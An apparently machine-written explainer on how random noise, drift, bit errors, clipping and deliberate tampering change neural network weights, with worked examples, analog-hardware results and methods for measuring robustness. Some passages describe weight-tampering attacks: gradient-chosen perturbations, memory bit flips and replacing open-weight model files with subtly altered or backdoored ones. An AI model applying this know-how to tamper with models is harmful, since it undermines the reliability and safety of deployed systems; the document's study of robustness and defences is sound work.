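# Random noise and deliberate tampering in neural network weights

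## What it means to change a network's weights

An artificial neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Some of those numbers come from the input, and the rest are the network's weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and the deployed network then uses them unchanged. Large models have a great many weights. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral AI's official description of a published language model, lists 675 billion.

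A perturbation is any difference between a network's weights as trained and its weights as used, whatever the cause. Memory chips misread bits, analog memory cells lose their settings over time, and engineers round weights to save space. People can also tamper with weights to break a network or make it misbehave in a way they choose.

### A network with six weights

A very small network is enough to show what a perturbation does. This one has two inputs, two intermediate values (hidden units) and one output:

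h₁ = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

h₂ = max(0, w₃x₁ + w₄x₂)

f(x; w) = w₅h₁ + w₆h₂

A positive output means "yes" and a negative one "no". Suppose training produced the weights w = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.25, 1, −2). For the input x = (1, 2), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so the output is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which means "yes".

Adding 0.3 to w₄ raises the second hidden unit to 1.1 and lowers the output to −0.7, a no. Adding 0.3 to w₂ instead raises the output to 1.1, a firmer yes. If a is the list of changes, one for each weight, the perturbed network is f(x; w + a). Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks*, define the output change as the trained network's output minus the perturbed network's output. The output change is 1.2 for the change to w₄ and −0.6 for the change to w₂.

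Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, and that measure is the loss. A simple choice is the squared distance from the right answer. If the right answer is 1, the trained network's loss on this input is 0.25. The change to w₄ raises it to 2.89, while the change to w₂ lowers it to 0.01, so a perturbation can even help on a particular input. (Real losses average over many examples.)

The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay put. In the example it is (−1, −2, 2, 4, −1.5, −0.5), and the steepest slope belongs to w₄. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the effect of a small change with the standard expansion

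change in loss ≈ aᵀg + ½aᵀHa

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix that records how fast the slopes themselves change. For the 0.3 added to w₄, the slope contributes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and the curvature another 1.44. Together they give 2.64, exactly the rise from 0.25 to 2.89. The gradient alone would have predicted less than half of it. It becomes a better guide as the change shrinks, and 0.3 is not small for this network.

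### Noise, drift and clipping

The simplest model of accidental changes to weights is additive Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number to each weight. These numbers are drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve's standard deviation σ sets their typical size. Proportional noise instead multiplies each weight by (1 + ε), where ε is random. If ε has a standard deviation of 5%, w₆ = −2 typically changes by 0.1 and w₄ = −0.25 by about 0.01, while a weight of zero does not change.

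Hardware noise does not fit neatly into either category. Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and the noise in a cell depends on the value it holds. *ASSERT* (2026), a study of image generators on such chips, uses additive noise whose variance depends on the weight's magnitude, and bases this noise model on measurements from several physical chips. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a formula in which the noise also depends on the largest weight.

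Weight errors also differ in when they occur. *Over-the-Air Multi-Sensor Inference with Neural Networks Using Memristor-Based Analog Computing* (2025) separates programming noise, which enters once when the chip writes the weights, from read noise, which differs at every computation. Stored values also drift, changing gradually after they are written. For one type of cell, *VeRA+* (2026) uses a statistical model from IBM in which the conductance after t seconds has shifted by a random amount with mean 0.089 · log t and standard deviation 0.042 · log t + 0.4118, both in microsiemens. Because of the logarithm, the average shift between the first second and the tenth equals that between the first day and the tenth. Because the mean is not zero, drift pushes cells one way on average, unlike zero-centred noise. *VeRA+* then adds 5% proportional noise to allow for differences between devices.

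Clipping limits every weight to a fixed range. It belongs on the list even though engineers do it deliberately and with good intentions. Clipping the small network to the range from −1 to 1 after training changes w₆ from −2 to −1 and the output from 0.5 to 1. If the limit applies throughout training, the network learns within that range and its weights don't need to be clipped afterwards.

### How a computer stores a weight

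Digital memory holds bits, so the effect of a memory fault depends on how the bits encode the weight. Storing each weight as one of a small set of values is quantization. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, describe a common scheme. With m bits and weights between −q and q, the step between neighbouring values is

Δ = q / (2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1)

and the memory holds the whole number nearest to w/Δ. To recover the weight, the computer multiplies by Δ.

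The first four weights of the small network lie between −1 and 1, so with 8 bits the step is 1/127, or about 0.0079. The weight w₄ = −0.25 becomes the integer −32, which represents −0.252. This quantization error of 0.002 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.508. A bit error can change the weight much more, depending on which bit flips. In the usual binary code for signed integers, −32 is 11100000. Flipping the last bit changes the integer by only one step, to −31, but flipping the first bit changes it to 96, which represents 0.756, and the output drops to −3.52.

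Stutz and colleagues point out that quantization errors are fixed once training ends, whereas accidental bit errors occur at random during use and can be far larger. They model accidental errors by giving every stored bit the same probability p of flipping. At p = 1%, a million 8-bit weights would have about 80,000 bit errors.

Floating-point formats work like scientific notation. The 32-bit version has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, which hold the digits. The exponent field stores the power of two plus 127, so a weight of −0.25, which is −1 × 2⁻², has 125 in that field. Flipping the sign bit gives +0.25, and flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 125 into 253 and the weight into roughly −8.5 × 10³⁷. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses 1.5 as its example and gives about 3.1 × 10³⁸ as the result of flipping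 the top exponent bit. The correct result is "not a number", because the flip fills the exponent field with ones, a pattern that the format reserves for special values.

Formats with fewer exponent bits limit the jump. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, a deployment guide for a 2026 model, lists most of the weights in an 8-bit floating-point format with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. In that format, flipping the top exponent bit changes −0.25 only to −64. The guide lists a few parts that stay in a 16-bit format with 8 exponent bits, where the jump is as large as in the 32-bit format.

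Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) note in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that quantized models generally keep some small groups of weights at high precision. In an integer format, flipping bit k (counting from zero) changes a weight by 2ᵏ steps. The largest possible change is 128 steps for an 8-bit integer and more than two billion for a 32-bit integer, though the steps may not be the same size in both formats.

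### How large is a change?

Most claims about tolerance concern changes "of a given size", and size can be measured in several ways. One measure is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another is the largest change to any single weight. Size can also mean the number of weights changed or the number of bits flipped. Sun and colleagues fix the Euclidean length of a change and cap the number of weights it may alter. Stutz and colleagues cap the number of flipped bits and allow at most one per weight.

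These measures can disagree wildly. Take three changes to a network with a million weights:

| Change | Euclidean length | Largest single change | Weights changed | Bits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move every weight by 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | at least 1,000,000 |
| Move one weight by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | at least 1 |
| Flip the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of −0.25 | 8.5 × 10³⁷ | 8.5 × 10³⁷ | 1 | 1 |

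By bit count the last change is the smallest possible, and by length it is absurdly large.

The number of weights also affects the overall size of a change. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares random changes with the most harmful ones at equal Euclidean length. For a model with 7 billion weights, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a length of about 837, which is 0.01 times the square root of 7 billion. This noise changes each weight only slightly, but a rule that fixes only the Euclidean length would also allow a change of 837 to a single weight.

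The absolute size of a change also means little without the scale of the weights. Multiplying the small network's first four weights by 10 and dividing its last two by 10 leaves the function it computes exactly the same. Adding 0.3 to w₄ in this rescaled network lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.38, so the answer remains yes, whereas the same addition changed the original network's answer from yes to no.

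### Who chooses the direction

Besides its size a change has a direction: which weights move, which way, and in what proportion. Suppose that one weight of the original small network moves up or down by 0.3. There are twelve such changes, and three of them turn the yes into a no. An accident that picks among the twelve at random does this damage one time in four. Somebody who has seen the gradient raises w₄ and succeeds every time. (In large networks the gap between random and chosen directions is much wider.)

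For the purpose of predicting harm, an attack differs from an accident in that someone chose the direction of the weight change with the harm in view. Bad intent alone is not enough, as shown by the attackers Stutz and colleagues mention who lower a chip's supply voltage. They intend damage but do not choose which bits fail, and the result looks like ordinary random error. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, is harder to classify because the new data determine the direction of the change, but the person who supplies the data may not intend any harm.

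How well an attacker can choose which weights to change depends on how much the attacker knows about the network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's layout but not its weights. Full knowledge is realistic when a model's weights are public. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads the weights of the model under attack, and anyone who has the weights and some example data can compute gradients. Keeping the weights secret does not fully protect a network, since Abumandour and colleagues ruin quantized networks without knowing the weight values.

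An attacker is also limited by access. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, reports that an attacker who flips bits in a running machine's memory can usually alter only a few, and needs physical access or a program on the same machine. Such an attacker changes very few weights, but the length of the change may be huge. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who can replace the whole model file before it reaches users, but cannot watch the model once it runs. This attacker can change every weight by an amount too small to stand out.

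### Changing the input instead

An attacker may alter a network's input instead of its weights. An input crafted to make an unaltered network fail is called an adversarial input. NIST calls control over the inputs "testing data control" and classifies the resulting attacks as evasion. It calls control over the parameters "model control" and classifies the resulting attacks as model poisoning.

Chen and colleagues observe that, for a given input, changing a network's first layer of weights has the same effect as changing the input, provided that the layer is rich enough to reproduce the effect. The small network meets this condition. With its trained weights, changing the input from (1, 2) to (1.48, 1.52) gives hidden units of 1.5 and 1.1 and an output of −0.7, just as when w₄ rose by 0.3. The match holds only for that input. The altered w₄ also lowers the output for the input (0, 3) from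 1.5 to 1.2, and it keeps distorting answers until somebody restores it. The matching input change need not be small. Here its Euclidean length is 0.68, more than twice that of the weight change.

### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether a network that tolerates random changes to its weights is also protected against deliberate ones. Sun and colleagues make the main argument that noise tolerance is little evidence of such protection, because random trials hardly ever hit the few steep directions that a gradient finds at once. Stutz and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that suitable training can harden a network against both random and chosen bit errors. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that noise tolerance itself can limit the harm of any small change, because a wide enough basin (a region around the trained weights in which random changes leave benchmark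 scores almost unchanged) caps the damage from even the worst direction. Others would not rely on tolerance at all. They think the sensible defence is to check the stored weights against a trusted record and reject or repair any that differ.

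## How noise, drift, bit errors and clipping affect trained networks

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, trace the study of hardware fault tolerance in neural networks to the early 1990s, when a fault usually meant that a unit had stopped working entirely. In 1994 Murray and Edwards reported that networks trained with random noise on their weights ("synaptic noise") tolerated faults better. Most networks are not trained this way, and how much random weight changes degrade their performance depends a good deal on how the hardware stores the weights.

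### Memory at low voltage

The power a chip uses varies with the square of its supply voltage, so engineers try to run memory at as low a voltage as they can. Below a certain voltage some memory cells start to fail, and the error rate climbs exponentially as the voltage drops further. According to Stutz and colleagues, a network that could tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would save roughly 30% of the memory's energy. Common error-correcting codes can't correct that many errors, because they repair only one wrong bit per 64-bit word, and at a 1% error rate about 13.5% of words contain two or more.

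The random bit error model gives each memory cell a number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The cell flips its bit if u ≤ p, where p is the error rate at the current voltage. Lowering the voltage raises p but doesn't change u, so every cell that failed at the higher voltage also fails at the lower one, along with some new cells. Another chip has different values of u and therefore different failing cells. A chip at a steady voltage runs the same damaged network every time, and the damage may be mild or severe depending on the chip. Real chips don't fit the model exactly. Stutz and colleagues show measurements from one chip whose errors line up in columns, and they note that flips from 1 to 0 may not be as likely as flips from 0 to 1.

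They injected random bit errors into an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Random guessing gives a 90% error rate. The five versions below all store their weights as 8-bit integers and differ only in how they encode them.

| Encoding of the weights | Test error, no bit errors | Test error at p = 0.05% | Test error at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63% | 86.01% | 90.71% |
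| One range per layer | 4.36% | 5.51% | 24.76% |
| Range fitted to each layer's lowest and highest weight | 4.36% | 6.47% | 40.78% |
| Fitted range, unsigned integers | 4.42% | 6.97% | 17.00% |
| Fitted range, unsigned integers, rounding to nearest | 4.32% | 5.10% | 11.28% |

At a bit error rate of p = 0.05%, encoding the weights with a single range for the whole network brings the classifier close to guessing, while using a separate range for each layer raises its error by about one percentage point. Without bit errors, the encodings perform similarly, so testing only under that condition would give no reason to prefer one.

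Most of the difference comes from errors in the top bit of each integer. Flipping that bit changes a weight by about q, the edge of the range. If the largest weight is 2 in one layer and 0.1 in another, a single range has its edge at 2 for both, so a top-bit error in the second layer changes a weight by about 20 times that layer's largest weight, whereas with a range per layer the change is only about 0.1. These errors are common enough to matter, since at p = 0.05% about 500 of every million weights have their top bit flipped. Without bit errors, the wide range does little harm because the step between neighbouring values is only 2/127, or about 0.016.

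Fitting the range to each layer's lowest and highest weight makes the steps finer still, but at p = 0.5% it raised the error from 24.76% to 40.78%. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the sign bit, which no longer marks the sign of the weight once the range is off-centre. Switching to unsigned integers removed the problem at this error rate. The last improvement came from rounding each weight to the nearest step instead of dropping the fraction. In networks trained with weight clipping and only 4 bits per weight, the test error at p = 0.05% was 5.75% with rounding and 90.40% without it.

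Bit errors distort weights much more than quantization does. For an 8-bit network, Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33.6 decibels for quantization error, which means that the typical weight is about 48 times as large as the typical rounding error. For random bit errors at p = 1%, the ratio was −0.65 decibels, so the errors were slightly larger overall than the weights themselves, even though fewer than 8% of the weights contained a flipped bit. This is possible because the squared error from a flip grows fourfold with each more significant bit, so flips in the top bit account for three quarters of the total.

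### Programming noise, read noise and drift

An analog chip multiplies by applying a voltage across a memory cell, which produces a current equal to the voltage times the cell's conductance. The currents in a column of cells add up, and a converter at the end of the column turns the sum into a digital number. Many chips represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells, since a conductance can't be negative.

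Repeating a computation and averaging the results reduces read noise, which changes with each read, but not programming noise. A cell meant to hold 10 microsiemens may stay at 10.4 until it is rewritten. Like the bit errors of a particular chip, this error persists across repeated computations.

Drift adds a slow change on top of both. In phase-change memory, which stores a value in the physical structure of a material, the usual model is a power law:

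G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here G(t₀) is the conductance at the first reading, t₀ is the cell's age at that moment, and the exponent ν sets the speed of the drift. For example, if ν = 0.05 and the first reading is 20 seconds after programming, every tenfold increase in age multiplies the conductance by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Most of the loss comes early. The conductance falls to 66% of its first reading after one day, 49% after a year and 44% after ten years.

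Drift would be easy to undo if every cell drifted by the same factor. Multiplying all the weights of the six-weight network by 0.49 shrinks its output from 0.5 to 0.12, because the factor applies once in each layer. Multiplying each layer's result by 1/0.49, or about 2.04, restores the output to exactly 0.5. Chip designers use a similar correction. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) applies one correcting factor per layer in simulations of phase-change memory.

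Real cells drift at different rates, however, and a common factor can't correct the differences. Suppose the cell holding w₅ has an exponent of 0.06 and the cell holding w₆ has 0.04. After a year they keep 42% and 56% of their conductance. The factor of 2.04 then leaves w₅ about 13% too small and w₆ about 15% too large. Even with perfect weights in the first layer, the output is now 0.15 instead of 0.5. Changing the factor would shrink one weight's error but enlarge the other's. The remaining error behaves like random noise that grows with age.

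### Language models on analog hardware

Not all of the trouble on an analog chip comes from its weights. The chip must also turn each digital input into a voltage, with limited precision and some noise. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, simulated Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on a question-answering test scored by word overlap with the right answer. Without adaptation it scored 7 out of 100. They then trained adapters, small sets of extra weights whose output the hardware adds to that of the frozen original weights. The adapted model scored 19 with noisy inputs and 31 with perfect ones, although the weights had the same write precision in both cases. (Some of the gain over 7 is simply practice at the task.)

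In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2024) simulated Llama 3.1 8B assuming high-precision converters, so their scores mostly reflect noise in the weights. They added Gaussian noise with a relative amplitude of 6.7% to the original weights and trained digital adapters about 0.5% the size of the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their nine tests.

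| Test | Digital model | Noisy, unadapted | Noisy, adapted | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 78.91 | 29.48 | 67.71 | 25 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.60 | 42.10 | 80.10 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.10 | 29.42 | 54.71 | about 25 |
| WinoGrande (resolving references) | 73.88 | 51.78 | 55.80 | 50 |

Without adaptation, the model scores close to chance on three of the four tests. Adaptation recovers 38 of the 49 points lost on HellaSwag but only 4 of the 22 lost on WinoGrande, so the reported recovery depends a lot on the test.

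The noise level may also be unrealistically high. Li and colleagues use 6.7% noise as a stand-in for a much more detailed simulation of phase-change cells. In that simulation, before any drift, the adapted model scored 76.21% on HellaSwag. With plain Gaussian noise it scored 76.54% at an amplitude of 3% and 75.34% at 4%, so the simulated cells lowered accuracy about as much as Gaussian noise of 3% to 4%.

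Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, need some untangling. At 3% noise the unadapted model solved 37.98% of the problems and the adapted one 70.74%. Li and colleagues describe the gap to the digital model as shrinking from nearly 30 points to about 15, but the digital model is not the same in the two comparisons. It scored 67.63% originally and 85.06% after training of its own on the same kind of problem. The adapted analog model beats the original digital model by 3 points, because its adapters learned some mathematics while they learned to live with the noise. It trails the digital model that had equivalent training by 14 points, and this is the fairer measure of what the noise still costs. Nearly all of that cost appears between 2% noise, where the adapted model still scored 83.55%, and 3%. (Li and colleagues also mention a gap of 2.5 points under reduced noise.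 Their own scores put it at 1.5 points for 2% noise and 0.5 for 1%.)

Drift does less damage, at least to an adapted model. Li and colleagues simulated ten years of drift in MobileBERT, a language network with about 25 million weights, and applied a single global correction for it. The network's score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 89.06 to 85.36. The drop was smaller for recognising positive and negative film reviews (91.2 to 90.0) and larger for judging whether a sentence is grammatical (46.0 to 37.3).

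The results above all come from simulations. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, ran two 8-billion-weight models on a cluster of 16 real analog chips, which carried out the main matrix multiplications while digital hardware did the rest. On GSM8K, Llama-3 fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while LLaDA fell only from 70.2% to 62.8%. Llama-3 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and never goes back, so an early error becomes part of the text it builds on. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from a masked text and fills it in over many rounds, leaving uncertain positions for later.

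Feng and colleagues found in simulation that drawing new noise in every round gave no consistent benefit over keeping the same noise throughout, so LLaDA's advantage doesn't seem to come from noise averaging out over the rounds. They also forced a small diffusion model to settle a token either in the first round or eight rounds later. Settling it later reduced the mismatch in the following text from 0.835 to 0.265. Timing therefore seems to matter, though Llama-3 and LLaDA also differ in their training and in the number of worked examples they received in the test.

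The noise on these chips, about 15% of each weight, isn't comparable to the 3% that nearly halved Llama 3.1's score in simulation, because the two percentages are relative to different quantities. Feng and colleagues use proportional noise, which barely changes small weights.

### When a few large weights set the scale

Analog arrays share a weakness with 8-bit integers. Both have a fixed range, and the largest weight in a group determines how much each unit of that range represents. Suppose the cells of an array hold up to 25 microsiemens, the limit in Li and colleagues' MobileBERT simulations, and the largest weight in the array is 2. Each microsiemens then represents 0.08, so an error of half a microsiemens moves a weight by 0.04. If most weights are around 0.05, that error is almost as large as the weights themselves. If the largest weight were 0.2, the same physical error would move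 a weight by only 0.004.

Karfakis and Gupta write the error in a weight as ΔW = s · ΔG, where ΔG is the error in conductance and the largest weight sets the scale s. In their simulations, this error makes ordinary pretrained models far less accurate on cheap analog hardware. The 14-billion-weight language model Phi-4 falls from an average of 74.4% on four multiple-choice tests to 27.0% one day after programming on resistive memory with 6-bit output converters. Guessing would give about 25%. The image classifier ViT-B/16 falls from 84.5% to 37.4%.

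They repair much of this without training anything. A rotation R is a matrix that mixes numbers without changing their overall Euclidean length. For any rotation,

Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x

so the chip can store RW in place of W, and a digital circuit can undo the rotation afterwards. The network computes the same function as before, but the stored weights are more even. A suitable rotation turns the four weights (2, 0, 0, 0) into four weights of size 1, which halves the largest value and with it the scale s. Karfakis and Gupta rotate the inputs as well and subtract their average, and the two models climb back to 72.2% and 82.9%.

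The rotations also help the low-precision converters, because large outputs cause problems for the converters just as large weights do for the cells. Phi-4's 47-point fall and its recovery therefore reflect converter error as well as weight noise. Still, two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function can differ by 45 points on the same noisy chip, which makes it hard to treat noise tolerance as a property of a trained network.

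Clipping the weights after training is a cruder way to narrow the range. A layer might have a million weights, most of them around 0.05 in size and one of 2. With 8 bits and a range of ±2, the step is about 0.016, and the rounding errors of the whole layer have a Euclidean length of about 4.5. Clipping at 0.2 makes the step ten times smaller and reduces that length to 0.45. It also cuts the large weight from 2 to 0.2, an error of 1.8. The total error then has a length of about 1.9, less than half of what it was. An error in the top bit also becomes ten times smaller. Clipping therefore reduces the error in this layer by any measure that adds up errors over all the weights.

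Whether clipping helps a network depends on what the large weights do. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can destroy a language model's ability to produce sensible text. Most outliers are not like this. Yu and colleagues could clip the others and use simple rounding on much larger blocks of weights, as long as they preserved the super weight. A single limit on all weights would clip the super weight along with the other outliers.

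A model may pass a test with small Gaussian noise even if its output depends critically on one large weight, because the noise changes that weight by only a tiny fraction of its value.

The amount of clipping a network tolerates also varies. For MobileBERT, Li and colleagues limited the stored weights to a few standard deviations and trained the adapters to compensate for the limit. The reading-comprehension score was 89.06 with a limit of 3 standard deviations and 89.51 with a limit of 2.5, but training collapsed at 2. If the weights followed a bell curve, a limit of 2.5 would clip about 1% of them and a limit of 2 nearly 5%. Li and colleagues did not clip the weights of Llama 3.1, citing experience from quantizing large language models.

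### Larger models tolerate more noise

Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to six Qwen2.5 models, which share a general design but differ in size. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, got steadily worse as the noise grew. Larger models had a basin, a range of noise they tolerated before their scores collapsed. Measured in noise per weight, the basin of the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight model. Because the larger model also has more weights, the vector of all the weight changes it tolerates is roughly four times as long.

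The edge of the basin lies in different places for different abilities. In the 7-billion-weight model, scores for mathematics and general knowledge stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to a standard deviation of 0.0015. The score for refusing harmful requests stayed at 1 up to 0.001. Coding was the most fragile:

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.0045 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
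| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0 |

The flatness comes partly from the scoring. These tests count each answer as right or wrong, and a network can change a good deal before an answer changes. In the six-weight network, for example, the output for the input (1, 2) is 0.5, and noise with standard deviation σ on every weight moves it by about 5.2σ, to a first approximation. At σ = 0.01 the output moves by about 0.05 and the answer practically never changes. The answer changes about 3% of the time at σ = 0.05 and about 17% at σ = 0.1. A count of right answers would therefore stay flat at first and then decline, even though the output moves at every noise level.

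Chen and colleagues accept that the scoring matters. When they used the probability that a model assigns to the correct text, the basin disappeared and the curve was smooth. They don't think thresholds are the whole explanation, however, because models inside the basin often reworded their answers and still reached the right result. This is a reasonable argument for real redundancy, but it also means that noise inside the basin still changes the text a model writes.

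Larger models also lost less performance in other experiments. Over ten simulated years of drift, Li and colleagues' adapted MobileBERT lost nearly 4 points, while BERT-Base (108 million weights) lost 0.63 and BERT-Large (334 million) lost 0.48. They suggest that larger models have more redundant representations, which is plausible, but they did not test it. With Karfakis and Gupta's rotations and 6-bit and 8-bit converters, models with 8 and 14 billion weights came within 4 points of their digital scores, while models with 1 and 1.7 billion had larger gaps.

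Size does not protect a model once the errors are large enough, as Phi-4's fall to 27.0% shows. It is also unclear how far the trend continues, because the largest model in any of these experiments has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of the 675 billion in Mistral Large 3.

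## How tolerance of weight changes is measured

Engineers usually test a network for noisy hardware by simulating many copies of it, giving each copy its own random weight errors, and averaging the scores. Yan, Hu and Shi (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, say these tests usually use up to 10,000 copies. They argue that an average isn't enough for flight controls or medical devices, where one bad copy can kill people.

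### Mean, percentile and worst case

Let S(w) be a network's score, such as the percentage of test images it classifies correctly, and let a be the list of changes to its weights. Researchers use three measures:

mean score = E[S(w + a)]

k-th percentile score = the largest s for which P[S(w + a) < s] ≤ k/100

worst-case score = min S(w + a) over all a with ‖a‖ ≤ r

Here E is the average and P the probability over random draws of the change a, and ‖a‖ is the size of a under the researcher's chosen measure. The mean and percentile scores depend on how likely each change is, while the worst-case score depends only on which changes fall within the limit r.

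Suppose ten simulated copies of a network score 92, 91, 91, 90, 90, 90, 89, 89, 88 and 40. The mean score is 85. For k = 10, one copy in ten may fall below the percentile score, so that score is 88. It is higher than the mean because the copy that scored 40 lowers only the mean. If that copy had scored 0, the mean would drop to 81 and the percentile score would still be 88.

In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prefer the percentile score with a small k, such as 1, for judging networks and as a training goal, because the absolute worst case may be too rare for engineers to use as a target. Even the 1st percentile takes many draws to estimate, since a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the worst 1%.

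The lowest score in a sample can be higher than the worst-case score, because some change outside the sample may do more harm. The six-weight network is small enough that the true worst case can be found. Suppose every weight may move by up to 0.05. For the input (1, 2), the output is lowest when w₃ and w₄ rise by 0.05 and the other four weights fall by 0.05. The output is then −0.05, which changes the answer from yes to no. There are 64 ways to move all six weights by exactly 0.05, and this is the only one that changes the answer. The network is therefore right in 98% of the 64 cases, but its worst-case score is zero. A network with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million such combinations, far too many to check.

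### What random draws can establish

If a share q of all random changes would lower the score, the chance that n random draws include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 10% and n = 44, that is 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.97%. So if none of 44 draws lowers the score, we can claim with 99% confidence that over 90% of random changes do not lower the score.

Chen and colleagues report, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave the safety score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. Their formula, the Clopper-Pearson bound, splits the 1% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit, which raises the number of clean draws needed for a 90% claim from 44 to 51. They report taking 100,000 draws. If all of them had been clean, they could have claimed more than 99.99%, so either 90% is a very cautious figure or many draws did change the score. The claim also does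 not show how much damage noise could do in the remaining directions.

The noise level in the claim is also in some doubt. Chen and colleagues say this test covered noise only up to 0.003. In their raw results, the same model's coding score is already zero at 0.006, although they also print sensible refusals from the model at 0.01.

Larger samples shrink the unexamined part but can't eliminate it. If 100,000 draws produce no failure, the probability of failure is below about 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Such a test would miss a failure with a probability of one in a million nine times out of ten. In a production run of ten million chips, each with its own random errors, about ten would fail this way.

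Getting a stable average takes far fewer random directions than ruling out rare harmful ones. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) measure a language model's safety under noise with an index called VISAGE, which averages the model's safety margin at many distances along random directions. They tried eight directions, found that three gave nearly the same average, and used three from then on. Three is a sensible number for estimating an average, but finding no harm in three directions would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 63% of directions cause harm. Qin and colleagues warn that an average can look stable after 100,000 draws that have still missed the catastrophic combinations.

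Large samples also take a long time. Yan and colleagues needed 313,800 minutes, or about seven months, for 100,000 draws on VGG-16, an image classifier. A gradient search for the worst change took less than three days.

### Searching for the worst change

A gradient search starts from the trained weights and changes them step by step towards lower scores, within the size limit. The number of correct answers can't guide the search directly, because a tiny step usually leaves it the same. Yan and colleagues instead use a smoother quantity, based on the gap between the output for the right class and the highest output for any wrong class. They allow each weight to change by at most 0.03. This limit reflects a procedure called write-verify, in which the chip reads each memory cell after writing it and corrects the value until the error is small enough.

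A search finds actual weight changes, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the search result and may be worse. For example, ResNet-18, another image classifier, scores 95.14% on CIFAR-10 with its trained weights. An earlier attack method found changes within the limit that lowered this to 10.00%, the level of random guessing, and the search by Yan and colleagues lowered it to 0.00% within the same limit.

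Their own search was also beaten on a smaller network called ConvNet, where it found a worst case of 4.27% and a quicker method they built later found 1.51%. They attribute this to the tuning of the original search. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the quicker method did worse (11.31% against 7.35%), so neither method is reliably stronger.

The worst case found by a search is a lower bound on the harm, because the search may miss a more damaging change. If the search lowers a network's score to 0%, no other change can do more harm by that measure. If the network still scores 60%, it may be able to maintain that score under every change within the limit, or the search may have been weak. Determining which is true requires a better search or a mathematical proof that covers every change within the limit.

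### One function, many sets of weights

All three measures depend on the scale of the weights, and that scale is partly arbitrary. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). For any positive number α,

max(0, αz) = α · max(0, z)

so multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next layer by α leaves every output the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this fact against a popular theory that networks do better on new data when the loss is flat around their trained weights. They showed that rescaling can make common measures of flatness almost meaningless, because it changes them without changing what the network does.

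Rescaling the layers of the six-weight network changes how well it tolerates noise. The table shows the effect of multiplying its first layer by α, dividing its second layer by α, and then adding Gaussian noise to every weight. The input is (1, 2), and the correct answer is yes.

| α | Typical change in the output | Chance of a wrong answer at σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2σ | 3% |
| 1.8 | 4.0σ | 0.6% |
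| 10 | 15.8σ | 26% |

The three versions compute the same function, but one is about forty times as likely as another to fail under the same noise. The curvature of the loss also changes. At α = 10, it falls from 32 to 0.32 for w₄ and rises from 4.5 to 450 for w₅.

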